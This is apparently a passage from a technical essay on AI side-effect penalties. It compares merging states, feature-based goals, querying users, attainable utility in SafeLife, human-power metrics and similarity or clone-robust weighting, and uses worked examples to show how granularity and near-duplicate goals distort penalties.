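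The algorithm did well in tests that match its assumptions. On a task in which the agent must find a long sequence of correct actions amid random noise, it succeeded with sequences of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, while methods based on bisimulation and on one-step inverse dynamics failed at every length. In a 7 by 7 gridworld with five drifting ellipses drawn over the image, it compared about 200,000 pairs of paths. With enough data, it never merged two paths that led to different states, but it failed to merge 56 pairs that led to the same state. Efroni and colleagues consider wrong merges more harmful than missed ones because they can stop an agent from exploring. Wrong merges are also worse for a side-effect penalty because they can hide a harm, though missed merges still give some goals too much weight. The guarantees hold only when the agent's actions have nearly predictable effects.

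One-step inverse dynamics has nevertheless worked in some simple worlds. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained a network without rewards on images of coloured dots that the agent could move. The network learned inverse dynamics and also had to predict its own next representation. When the agent controlled one dot and another moved at random, the representation varied in only two directions, which matched the position of the controlled dot. In a harder test with two independent dots, a pair that moved together and one random dot, it varied in six directions, again the number the agent could control. So a network can learn from images to ignore something that moves by itself. But the agent moved these dots directly, and the tests included no object like a vase, which the agent affects only once and by accident.

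The rule also depends on what the agent can do when the description is learned. If a later version of the robot gains a way to influence something new, such as the thermostat in the next flat, the old description will leave out the thermostat, and the robot can change it without penalty.

### What nobody would act on

The designer could also merge two microstates if no affected person could tell them apart, but this would ignore a poisonous gas that people can't detect. To avoid this, the designer could merge them only if no affected person would act differently on learning which was real. The gas would then stay in the description, because people told about it would leave the room. The position of a grain of dust could still be ignored, since nobody changes their plans on learning that it has moved by a centimetre.

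This rule can still merge states that differ in value. Suppose a savings tin holds either 100 coins or 50, and its owner would take it to the bank in either case. The two states fall in the same group, so a robot that loses half the coins receives no penalty. The rule resembles merging by best action, the last row of the table, which is also the one that can mislead a planner. Requiring equal value as well would separate the two states, but the designer would then have to know how much people value each state as well as what they would do in it.

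Deciding whose reactions count is also hard. Most people would do nothing if they learned that the dust on a kitchen counter contained traces of peanut, but a guest with a peanut allergy would stay out of the kitchen. A designer who asks only the family will merge the states with and without peanut, and the robot can then spread peanut crumbs without penalty. Similarly, the family may not mind if the robot wipes a smudge off the windowsill, but after a burglary that smudge may be the only fingerprint the police could have used.

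The groups get smaller as the grouping respects the details that more people care about. If ten people each care about a different yes-or-no detail, the coarsest grouping that respects all of them has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, or 2,048 with the vase, as many as in the room with ten grains of dust. If the grouping leaves out the allergic guest, the penalty misses that guest's loss, but including everybody's details can hide the vase as the dust did. Merging cannot give a detail partial weight, because two states count either as one goal or as two.

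Krakovna suspected that no penalty can be both useful and completely independent of human values. She thought the approach could still work as long as designing the penalty is easier than teaching an agent human values in general. Coarse sensors meet that standard but don't detect the gas. Predicting what every affected person would do on learning every detail is much harder, and may be no easier than teaching the agent human values.

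## Defining goals by features of the world

To merge states, a designer must decide which ones belong together, and every feature the designer keeps becomes part of every goal. A designer can instead define each goal by a single feature. The goal "vase intact" is then the set of all states in which the vase is intact, wherever the dust lies. These goals can overlap, so a state with an intact vase and a closed door belongs to both "vase intact" and "door closed", whereas merging puts each state in exactly one group.

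In the room with a vase and ten grains of dust that stay disturbed, making each value of each feature a goal gives 22 goals, instead of 2,048 with one goal per state. Disturbing a grain or breaking the vase makes one goal unreachable, which adds 1/22 ≈ 0.045 to the penalty regardless of order. With one goal per state, breaking the vase after disturbing ten grains added only 0.0005. If both of the robot's routes disturb the same ten grains, the robot avoids the vase for any β between 0.37 and 2.2 with feature goals, compared with between 0.977 and 1.001 with one goal per state.

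But if every step disturbs a new grain of dust, the careful route still has the larger penalty, because it affects twelve grains while the shorter route affects ten grains and a vase. Defining goals by features solves this problem only if the designer leaves dust off the list of features.

Single-feature goals also miss some harms. Suppose a room has two vases and enough glue to mend one of them. If the robot breaks both, people can still mend either one, but not both. Every single-feature goal is still reachable, so the penalty is 0. The designer could add a goal for every combination of features, but twenty yes/no features give about 3.5 billion combinations, since each feature can be required, ruled out or left open. Each irreversible change then rules out a third of the goals still reachable, so after ten disturbed grains, breaking the vase adds only 0.006 to the penalty.

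### Counting facts and blocked goals

Symbolic planning is a branch of AI that describes a state by listing the facts that are true in it, such as "the robot is at the door". Each action adds some facts and deletes others, and a planner looks for a sequence of actions that makes the facts in its goal true. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), defined three ways to count side effects in this setting:

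- **Changed facts**: facts that differ between the start and the end of the plan, though the goal didn't ask for the change.
- **Blocked goals**: goals that another agent could have reached before the plan but cannot reach after it. The designer supplies a list of goals, each paired with an agent.
- **Blocked plans**: goals that an agent can no longer reach by its intended course of action, even if it could find another way.

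The main example is a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three goals. The plan with the fewest changed facts changed 13 but still blocked all three goals, despite the cleaning. The plan that minimised blocked goals blocked only one.

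Minimising changed facts can make things worse for others. In one problem adapted from a standard floor-tile domain, it reduced the changed facts from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. The planner that minimised blocked goals blocked one goal in the truck problem and none in the other eleven test problems. It needed far more time, though, taking 38 seconds instead of half a second in the truck problem.

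Counting changed facts avoids some problems with granularity. Moving a cart changes two facts (it has left one position and is in another), whether there are 100 possible positions or 400. But the oil has one fact for each square, so on a map with squares half as wide, the same drive would leave about twice as many oily squares, while the beaver's wish to reach the tree would still be one goal.

To test speed, Klassen and colleagues also took a storage problem and added one copy, then two copies, of every object except the agents. The copies played no part in any goal. The ordinary plan blocked two of the four listed goals in all three versions, and the goal-preserving plan blocked none. Preparing the problem for the goal-preserving planner took 0.9 seconds without copies and 48.5 seconds with two copies. The copies slowed preparation but did not distort the count, because the list of goals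 stayed the same.

That protection comes from the designer who wrote the list. Klassen and colleagues allow a weight for each goal, which can stand for its probability or its importance, but their experiments set every weight to 1. If the designer had listed the wood as three goals, one for each of three logs, saving the wood but giving up the tree and the fountain would block two goals, while saving the tree and the fountain but giving up the wood would block three. The truck would then choose to save the wood, although the animals want the same things as before.

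In a related position paper, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise consider planners that learn their vocabulary of facts from data. They want this vocabulary to be rich, because a planner with no fact about vases cannot detect that one has broken. They accept that some of the side effects a rich vocabulary exposes will be irrelevant. A larger vocabulary therefore helps with unforeseen harms, but a penalty that counts all changed facts equally gives the trivial ones full weight. They had written their lists of goals by hand, and they suggest learning from data what other agents are likely to want.

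### Asking which features may change

A robot could also ask its user which features it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to turn off a switch in a home with doors, boxes and a carpet, any of which the robot might affect on the way. The robot may change only features that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. If it could do better with more permissions, it may ask about features the user hasn't mentioned. It picks its question to minimise the worst-case regret, the largest possible shortfall from what it could have achieved had it known the user's wishes. A shorter account, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), reports that the method is much faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better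 questions than the best known heuristic.

This method has no average for extra goals to distort. The cart's position is one feature whether it has 100 values or 400, and the user answers one question about it. But dividing the world into more features can mean more questions for the user. If every grain of dust is a feature, a robot that stirs up dust wherever it goes needs permission for every grain on its route. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for a way to ask about as few side effects as possible before the robot either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

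Permission to change a feature can also allow more than the user intends. A user who lets the robot move the cart probably doesn't mean to let it wedge the cart permanently in a corner. The robot can ask about this only if its description has a separate feature for whether the cart is wedged.

### Counting usable skills

In the mail room described earlier, Alamdari and colleagues counted the skills people could still use. They define their probabilities over the sets of states in which a skill can start, so two skills that a person can start in exactly the same states are a single entry. This removes exact duplicates but not near-duplicates. If collecting package 1 requires that package 1 has arrived, and collecting package 2 requires that package 2 has arrived, the two skills have different starting states and count separately.

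One version of their reward also provides a partial remedy. It gives each person a weight, and the probabilities of that person's possible value functions add up to 1. However many goals a designer lists for someone, those goals share that person's weight. If we apply this to the mail room, splitting person E's one skill into ten no longer matters. With the key in Room 2, four of the five people can collect their packages, and the score is 80 per cent again instead of 29. This works because a designer can't easily count one person as two. But Alamdari and colleagues also allow subgroups in place of individuals, and a designer can divide people into subgroups in many ways.

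### A cart and a switch

Features need a similar grouping. For example, suppose a workshop has a cart that can stand in any of 100 positions and a switch that can be up or down. The agent can move both freely, but it can also permanently wedge the cart in a corner or jam the switch. If each value of each feature is one goal, there are 102 goals. Without discounting, jamming the switch puts one goal out of reach, for a penalty of 1/102 ≈ 0.01, while wedging the cart puts 99 out of reach, for a penalty of 99/102 ≈ 0.97.

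If the designer now records the cart's position on a grid twice as fine in both directions, there are 400 positions. The penalty for jamming the switch falls to 1/402 ≈ 0.0025, although nothing about the switch has changed.

The obvious repair is to average within each feature first and then across features. With F features, of which feature f has n(f) values, each value of f gets the weight

1/(F · n(f))

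instead of the same weight as every other value in the list. Jamming the switch now has a penalty of ½ · ½ = 0.25, and wedging the cart has ½ · 99/100 = 0.495. The table compares these penalties with those from one goal per complete state.

| What counts as one goal | Jam switch, 100 positions | Wedge cart, 100 positions | Jam switch, 400 positions | Wedge cart, 400 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
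| each complete state | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.9975 |
| each value of each feature | 0.010 | 0.971 | 0.0025 | 0.993 |
| each value, averaged within its feature first | 0.25 | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.499 |

The switch gets its smallest share of the weight in the middle row. When goals are complete states, every cart position occurs once with the switch up and once with it down, so adding positions doesn't change the switch's share. Adding positions does shrink that share if each feature value is listed as a separate goal. A designer who moves from states to features to avoid overcounting can therefore make it worse, unless they also average within features.

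Averaging within features works well for changes that freeze a feature. A frozen feature with n values loses a share 1 − 1/n of them, which is always between a half and 1, so the choice of granularity can't change the penalty by more than a factor of two. The penalty for a partial loss can vary much more. If the vase is a feature with one intact value and 99 arrangements of shards, the penalty for breaking it is 1/100 within the feature, the same as with one goal per state. The gas leak that made five of a hundred meter readings unreachable still gets a penalty of only 5/100 within its feature.

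The repair also depends on what counts as one feature. Suppose the designer describes the cart by ten features that all follow from its position: its row, its column and its distances from eight landmarks. Including the switch, there are now eleven features, and the penalty for jamming the switch falls from 0.25 to 1/11 · ½ ≈ 0.045. If the designer instead describes the cart by one feature and the switch by ten yes/no features that always change together (the lever is up, the circuit is closed, the lamp is lit and so on), the penalty is 0.45 for jamming the switch and 0.09 for wedging the cart. Correlated features distort an average over features just as near-duplicate states distort an average over states.

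### Learned features in SafeLife

In large environments a designer may not be able to write down the features, so researchers have tried learning them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, which is based on Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and it comes to life, survives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that sees a 25 by 25 window of cells and can move, create or destroy a living cell next to it, or do nothing. Cells in the eight squares around the agent don't come to life or die on their own, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds.

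In three of the four tasks, the agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas: *append-still-easy*, *append-still*, which has more green cells to disturb, and *append-spawn*, in which generators keep adding yellow cells at random. In the fourth, *prune-still-easy*, it earned reward for removing red cells. None of the rewards depended on the green cells. To score side effects, Turner and colleagues compared the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been had the agent never acted. The score was the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other (the Wasserstein distance). A score of 0 means no disturbance, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

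The designer cannot expect a network to learn the values of a reward function that assigns an independent random number to each of billions of states. Turner and colleagues therefore used a single auxiliary reward function derived from images. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. They then used the resulting images to train an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks, one that compresses each image and one that reconstructs it from the compressed version. Here the compressed version was one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. Another network learned the attainable values of this reward for a million steps, and then the agent trained on its task with the penalty.

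For comparison, another agent used a random projection, which assigns each pixel of a shrunken image a random weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the weighted brightness. The table gives side effects as a share of those caused by an agent trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, learned encoder | Side effects, random projection | Task reward, learned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
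| append-still-easy | 28% | similar to another unpenalised agent | higher |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about 100% | about equal |
| append-still | 63% | slightly more than with the encoder | lower |
| append-spawn | 39% | 52% | 111% |

(In one sentence Turner and colleagues also list the projection agent among those that did extremely poorly on append-spawn, which conflicts with their own figures.)

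The encoder did better than the projection on every task, but some of the difference may come from the penalty strengths. The published settings list a strength of 0.001 for the projection agent, while the encoder agent's strength rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The two strengths aren't directly comparable, because a weighted sum over many pixels can be much larger than an encoder's output.

A third agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its initial state. This is close to counting changed facts, with one fact per cell. On prune-still-easy and append-still, this agent caused fewer side effects than the encoder agent but earned less reward. These tasks are static, so the agent probably caused any change. On append-spawn, where the generators keep changing cells, it usually earned no reward, probably because random yellow cells dominated the penalty. That makes this result the closest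 these experiments come to trivial details overwhelming a uniform count. The starting-state baseline also contributed.

Attainable utility is more lenient towards changes the agent can undo, and Turner and colleagues proved a bound on this. If the agent can get from one state to another in k steps and back again in k steps, the best total reward differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

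for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. With their γ of 0.97 and k = 3, this is 2.9, compared with a ceiling of 33.3. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states or goals, so adding details that the agent can quickly put back cannot produce a large average penalty.

### What happened when the encoding grew

Turner and colleagues also varied the settings on append-still-easy, with three sets of levels and five random seeds for each. They tried encodings of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers. For the larger encodings, an auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the numbers. For most sizes of the training set, larger encodings were associated with more side effects, as we would expect if a finer description let trivial details into the penalty.

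This evidence is only suggestive, because larger encodings also gave rewards that were harder to learn. Every value network trained for a million steps regardless of encoding size, so the agents with large encodings probably had less accurate estimates of what they could attain. That alone could explain the extra side effects. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train each network until it was equally accurate, or add irrelevant detail to the levels while keeping the encoding fixed. One exception was the encoding with 16 numbers, which showed potential to reduce side effects substantially without reducing reward when every episode took place in a new level. Turner and colleagues suspected that one number may be too few to describe a large variety of levels.

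They also tried one, two, four and eight auxiliary reward functions, and were surprised that four and eight did worse than one. In the gridworlds, more functions had helped. They again suggested that attainable values are correlated across reward functions, which would explain why one can be enough but not why eight should be worse.

The settings suggest that this sweep did not test a wider variety of goals. It kept the default encoding of one number, so the auxiliary rewards were the encoder's output or, at most, positive multiples of it. Eight such functions rank all states the same way, so they are eight copies of one goal. Because the penalty averages over the functions, adding copies would change at most its scale. The worse results must then come from how the networks learned or from the scale, so they don't show that a larger set of different goals would do harm.

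Some of the results are more robust. For every training set size, the penalised agent caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent, even with the worst setting in the sweep. With the default settings, it earned 98 per cent of the unpenalised agent's reward and caused just over half as many side effects. A penalty based on one learned feature can therefore be useful in a detailed and partly random environment. But in the main comparison, the agents were tested on the same levels they were trained on. An autoencoder is also trained to keep whatever helps it reconstruct an image, so it may lose a small vase if a large patch of changing wallpaper accounts for more of the pixels.

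### Which goals count in measures of human power

A related line of work measures what people can achieve and asks an AI system to preserve or increase it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over possible goals g, V(g) is the probability that the person attains g if they pursue it, and ζ is a number above 1, usually 2, that favours reliable outcomes. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The robot neither knows nor guesses which goal the person actually has.

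Each goal is a set of states that represents an event someone might want. Heitzig and Potham decided against single states as goals, partly because the resulting measure would "not behave well under world model refinements". Suppose a person can decide whether a vase ends up in the hall or the kitchen. With one goal per room, their power is 1 bit. Now suppose that the model also records which of 1,000 arrangements the dust takes, and that chance decides the arrangement. With one goal per complete state, there are 2,000 goals, each of which the person attains with probability 1/1,000. With ζ = 2, the squared probabilities sum to 0.002, so the person's power is about −9 bits. If the person can also choose the arrangement of the dust, their power is about +11 bits, although their control over the vase is the same.

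Heitzig and Potham suggest dividing the possible final states into groups and treating each group as a goal, but do not specify how to choose the groups. In their experiment, a robot shares a gridworld with a person behind a locked door, and every open cell is a goal for the person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any reward for doing so. This result depends on a sensible choice of feature, the person's position. With one goal per cell, larger rooms count for more, so a robot that could unlock either a storeroom with forty cells or a bathroom with four would open the storeroom.

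The logarithm removes one distortion. Suppose a person in the workshop can control the cart and the switch, and each combination of position and setting is a goal, which gives log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. Jamming the switch halves the number of combinations, so the penalty is exactly 1 bit whether the cart has 100 positions or 400. Penalties for irreversible changes to separate things also add up, so breaking a vase adds 1 bit whether it happens before or after ten grains of dust are irreversibly disturbed. But each grain also adds 1 bit. If the goals are instead the 102 separate values (100 positions and 2 settings), the penalty for jamming the switch is only 0.014 bits.

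In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive a similar formula from axioms. The coverage axiom requires every state to belong to at least one goal. The neutrality axiom requires power to depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Neutrality rules out giving important goals more weight, so near-duplicates can be corrected for only in the choice of goals. Under a third axiom, adding an unattainable goal changes nothing, which is an advantage over an average, where unattainable goals reduce the weight of all the others. Attainable near-duplicates still raise the total, so an appendix proposes the canonical list with one goal per state, although the 2025 paper had given a reason to avoid such lists.

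People's mistakes limit how far near-duplicates can inflate the measure. Heitzig and Potham model a person who picks the option they want out of k with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β here measures how reliably the person chooses. A robot that maximises the person's power then offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, because more options would cause too many errors. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, but they can be trivial. If each shade of white paint is its own goal, a choice among 19 shades gives the person 2.4 bits of power, while a choice between two quite different meals gives 0.86.

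Both papers express the hope that designers could derive the goals from language models, which contain a lot of information about what people want in general. That would leave out most arrangements of dust, since hardly anyone writes about wanting one. It might not settle how many shades of white to list, because people do write about paint colors. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach by looking for faults such as a badly chosen level of granularity or a "convenient" set of goals that makes people look more powerful than they are.

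## Giving similar goals less weight

Nineteen shades of white paint are awkward to list, because they are more than one goal but hardly nineteen. A designer can keep all of them on the list and lower the weight of each goal the more it resembles the others. This requires a similarity s(g, x) for every pair of goals, from 0 for goals with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. The weight of goal g is then proportional to

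1 / Σₓ s(g, x)

where the sum runs over all goals, including g itself, which has a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a list contains two goals about a vase, with a similarity of 0.9, and an unrelated goal about a lamp. Each vase goal gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.526, and the lamp goal gets 1. Together the vase goals have 1.053 of the total weight of 2.053, or 51.3 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent under uniform weighting. If a list contains n exact copies of one goal, and nothing else on it resembles them, each copy gets 1/n and together they have the weight of one goal. Nineteen goals for different shades of white, with a similarity of 0.95 to one another, together weigh as much as 1.05 unrelated goals.

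### Shards and dust

This rule works well for the vase with one intact state and 99 arrangements of shards. If any two arrangements have a similarity of 0.9 and none resembles the intact vase, the penalty for breaking the vase rises from 0.01 to 0.474. The penalty is still 0.474 with a million arrangements, because n goals with similarity s to one another have a combined weight of n/(1 + (n − 1)s), which never exceeds 1/s.

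Giving similar goals less weight does not help when dust stays disturbed. In the room with a vase and ten grains, suppose the similarity of two states depends only on which objects differ between them. Every state then has the same number of other states at each level of similarity, so all 2,048 weights are equal. This is true even if the similarity ignores dust completely. The 1,024 states with an intact vase then share half the total weight and the 1,024 with a broken vase share the other half, so each state still has a weight of 1/2,048. Breaking the vase after disturbing ten grains adds 0.0005 to the penalty, as before.

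Merging solved this problem because reaching any state in a group counted as reaching the group. Under similarity weighting, the 1,024 states remain separate goals that the agent can lose one by one. So similarity weighting can correct for unequal numbers of copies, but not for copies that the agent loses at different times.

### Counting options in economics

Economists met the same problem in models of how people choose. In the standard example, a traveller is equally likely to go by car or by red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. A simple model that treats the blue bus as a third, equally attractive option predicts that the traveller will take a bus two times out of three, although the colour of the buses should not affect whether the traveller drives. The similarity rule gives the two buses a combined half of the total weight.

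The problem also arises in attempts to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that three plausible axioms force us to measure freedom by counting options:

- any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom
- two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone
- adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which offers more freedom.

*Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) illustrates the problem with a choice of transport. Having to drive a blue car and having to take the train may offer equal freedom. If a red car is then added to each option, the third axiom implies that a choice between a blue car and a red car offers as much freedom as a choice between the train and a red car. Few people would accept this. A penalty with one equally weighted goal per state makes the same assumption, since every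 state it counts adds the same amount, however similar it is to the others.

In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) count attributes instead of options. The diversity of a set is the total value of all attributes that at least one member has, counting each attribute once. If "is a car" is worth 9, each colour is worth 1 and "is a train" is worth 10, then the blue car, the red car and the train are each worth 10 alone. The two cars together are worth 11, while the red car and the train together are worth 20.

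This is closely related to defining goals by features. If each attribute is a goal, and we ignore discounting and chance, the penalty from the previous section is the fall in the diversity of the states the agent can reach. The theory also suggests how to weight combinations of features, such as "both vases intact", which were too numerous to weight one by one. In Nehring and Puppe's handbook chapter *Diversity*, the weight of a combination can be the product of one number for each feature. Twenty yes/no features then need only 60 numbers, three for each feature (required, ruled out or left open), instead of 3.5 billion.

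In the dusty room, suppose all three numbers are 1 for the vase, and for each grain they are 1 if a combination leaves the grain open and 0.01 otherwise. Disturbing a grain then removes about 1 per cent of the weight still within reach, and breaking the vase removes a third. If every step disturbs a new grain, the route through the vase has a penalty of 0.40 and the longer route around it has 0.11. The careful route now has the smaller penalty even though dust is still on the list, but the designer had to know that dust should get 0.01.

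Ecologists have a version that works directly with similarities. Most of their older diversity measures ignore how alike species are, so a community split equally between two species of fly scores the same as one split equally between chimpanzees and seahorses. *Measuring diversity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) built similarity into these measures. In the simplest case, with equally common species, diversity is the sum of 1/Σₓ s(g, x) over all species g, where Σₓ s(g, x) is the total by which we divided the weights above. This diversity can be read as an effective number of species. Two fly species with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.05 species, and our list of two vase goals and a lamp goal counts as 2.05 goals.

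### Weights that resist copying

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, deal with copies added by accident or on purpose. They place the items in a space and weight each one by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other item. With items at three corners of a square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy of the last item, a tenth of a side away, the pair's combined weight rises only to 0.42, but the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395.

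Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object to such jumps. They require that items close together have similar weights and that adding a copy leave the weights of distant items almost unchanged. In their method, every point in the space within a distance r of some item contributes an equal share of the weight, which is split equally among the items within r of that point. Two vase goals 0.1 apart on a line, with a lamp goal far away, together get 52.4 per cent of the weight if r = 0.5, but 66.7 per cent if r is 0.05 or less.

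This construction works only in Euclidean space. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the idea to any measure of distance. Its method links all items closer together than a chosen cut-off. In the simplest version, items with exactly the same links form a group, and each group gets equal weight, which its members share. The method averages these weights over all cut-offs up to a maximum.

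The difference matters for the shards. The similarity rule gave a penalty of 0.474 because we assumed the intact vase had nothing in common with the shards. For the table, we drop that assumption but keep the similarity of 0.9 between arrangements. We define distance as 1 minus similarity and average over cut-offs from 0 to 1.

| Similarity of the intact vase to each arrangement of shards | Penalty for breaking it, similarity rule | Penalty for breaking it, average over cut-offs |
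|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.474 | 0.451 |
| 0.01 | 0.312 | 0.446 |
| 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.402 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.206 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With the similarity rule, the intact vase loses most of its weight because its slight resemblances to the 99 arrangements add up. Averaging over cut-offs reduces its weight much less. In the last row, the similarity measure gives an intact vase and a heap of shards the same score as two heaps, so both rules return to uniform weights. This might happen if the measure compared camera images in which the vase fills a few pixels.

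None of these papers proposes its weights for side-effect penalties. Procaccia and colleagues want to improve learning from human feedback, Berriaud and Wattenhofer mainly want to combine AI benchmarks whose tasks overlap, and the 2026 paper is about news feeds flooded with variations of one post. The general form of Krakovna and colleagues' penalty allows such weights, so a designer could try them without changing anything else. Until someone does, the evidence for them in this setting is arithmetic like that above.

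### Chains of slightly different goals

Similarity is usually not transitive, since x can resemble y and y can resemble z even though x and z are quite different. Nehring and Puppe point out that we can then group y with either x or z, and the similarities give us no reason to prefer one grouping over the other.

Suppose a vase can stand at any whole centimetre along a one-metre shelf, which gives 101 goals, and there is one unrelated goal about a lamp. The designer counts two positions as similar if they are within some cut-off distance of each other. The table shows the lamp's share of the weight under our rule and under a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu, which counts the smallest number of groups the goals can be divided into so that all the goals in each group are similar to one another.

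| Cut-off | Lamp's share, similarity rule | Lamp's share, fewest groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1% | 1% |
| 1 cm | 3% | 2% |
| 10 cm | 16% | 9% |
| 50 cm | 42% | 33% |
| 100 cm | 50% | 50% |

The designer can therefore give the lamp anything from 1 to 50 per cent of the weight by choosing the cut-off. Berriaud and colleagues average over cut-offs because they think no single threshold can reliably separate duplicates from independent items. But someone still has to choose the maximum cut-off, and the simplest version of their method hardly reduces the weight of a chain. With a cut-off of 10 cm, the position at 50 cm is linked to every position from 40 to 60 cm, and its neighbour is linked to every position from 41 to 61 cm. Their links differ, so each position forms its own group. The lamp gets 1 per cent if the maximum is 50 cm, as under uniform weighting, and about 2 per cent if it is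 a metre.

This doesn't contradict the paper's guarantee, which limits the weight gained by adding any number of variants within a small distance of an existing item. Each position on the shelf is almost the same as the next, but the positions are too far apart overall to all fall within that distance. Many trivial details of a room, such as the temperature or the angle of a curtain, also vary continuously.

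### Similar goals that matter differently

Two urns may look exactly alike even though only one holds somebody's ashes. A similarity measure based on appearance makes "the first urn is whole" and "the second urn is whole" near-duplicates and gives them equal weight. The guarantees of Procaccia and colleagues don't cover such cases, because they assume that, for every person who gives feedback, the values of two items differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.

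A designer could measure similarity by the agent's effects rather than by appearance, counting two goals as similar if the agent's actions usually make both easier or both harder. Suppose the goals are an unbroken vase, a working lamp and a fridge that keeps somebody's insulin cold, and the lamp and the fridge share a socket. Anything that disables the socket ruins both goals, so their similarity is 1. The penalty for shorting the socket falls from 0.667 under uniform weighting to 0.5, the same as for breaking the vase, so a robot that has to do one or the other has no reason to protect the insulin.

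Goals can also be alike without being redundant. Suppose ten people each own an identical mug. A rule that treats keeping each mug whole as a copy of the same goal makes breaking all ten as bad as breaking one vase. Giving each person an equal share, as in one version of the reward by Alamdari and colleagues, would count ten losses. Deciding whether the mugs are one goal or ten takes a judgment about people that can't be made from the mugs' similarity alone.

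### Weights learned from people

Krakovna and colleagues pointed to a way to learn a weight for each state from human feedback. The method asks people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, then trains a network to find a reward function that explains their choices.

Weights on single states, however well the agent learns them, can't keep the penalty for breaking the vase large once dust has been permanently disturbed. If people care only about the vase, the 1,024 states with an intact vase share all the weight equally. After ten grains are disturbed, 1,023 of these states are already out of reach, so breaking the vase adds less than 0.001 to the penalty. The weights have to belong to goals such as "vase intact, wherever the dust lies", which again requires features.

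With features as goals, learned weights would help a great deal. Procaccia and colleagues use a common model in which a person prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability

eʳ¹ / (eʳ¹ + eʳ²)

where r1 and r2 are the values of the two items to that person. If people choose an intact vase over the exact position of a grain 99 times out of 100, the values differ by ln 99 ≈ 4.6. A designer who uses eʳ as the weight would give the vase 99 times the weight of the grain. In the room with 22 feature goals, if the other 21 have a weight of 1 each, breaking the vase has a penalty of 0.825 and disturbing a grain has 0.008. But the model measures how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much they care. Somebody might always pick a whole cup over a chipped one and hardly mind either way.

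Near-duplicates can also distort reward learning. Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding a near-copy of an item can substantially change the results of the standard way of learning rewards from comparisons. In a case study, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of reader who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward, but it gave art the highest after they added near-copies of some descriptions. When they gave similar descriptions less weight, the averages stayed roughly the same. They built the case to illustrate the problem and say that it doesn't show how common such copies are. A robot's clips would include many near-copies, since nearly all the clips would show the same room with slightly different dust.

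Weights might also come from a 2019 method by Shah and others that doesn't involve asking people questions. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that people have already arranged the room as they like it, and infers from the room's starting state which features matter. For example, an intact vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been avoiding it. Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to interfere with the sushi, like other methods that use the starting state as a baseline.

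### Whether the right weights make the penalty unnecessary

Side-effect penalties were supposed to spare the designer from describing what people value. But a designer who has to supply the right features, similarities or weights seems to be describing those values anyway. The commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* who thought that an agent would first need to understand human values added that, once we can teach an agent those values, it is unclear what the penalty contributes to safety. A system that knows that the insulin matters more than the lamp and that dust doesn't matter could pursue what people want directly.

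One reply is that a rough set of goals may be enough. The robot with the box saves two steps by walking through the vase. With γ = 0.99, β = 1 and no other penalty on either route, it goes around whenever breaking the vase has a penalty above 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. A designer who thinks the vase deserves half the weight could therefore set its weight 25 times too low and the robot would still go around it. The similarity rule's 0.076 in the table of shards would also protect the vase, but the uniform 0.01 would not. This tolerance only covers goals that are on the list. A harm that affects none of them has a penalty of 0 for every β, and a poisonous gas may be such a case.

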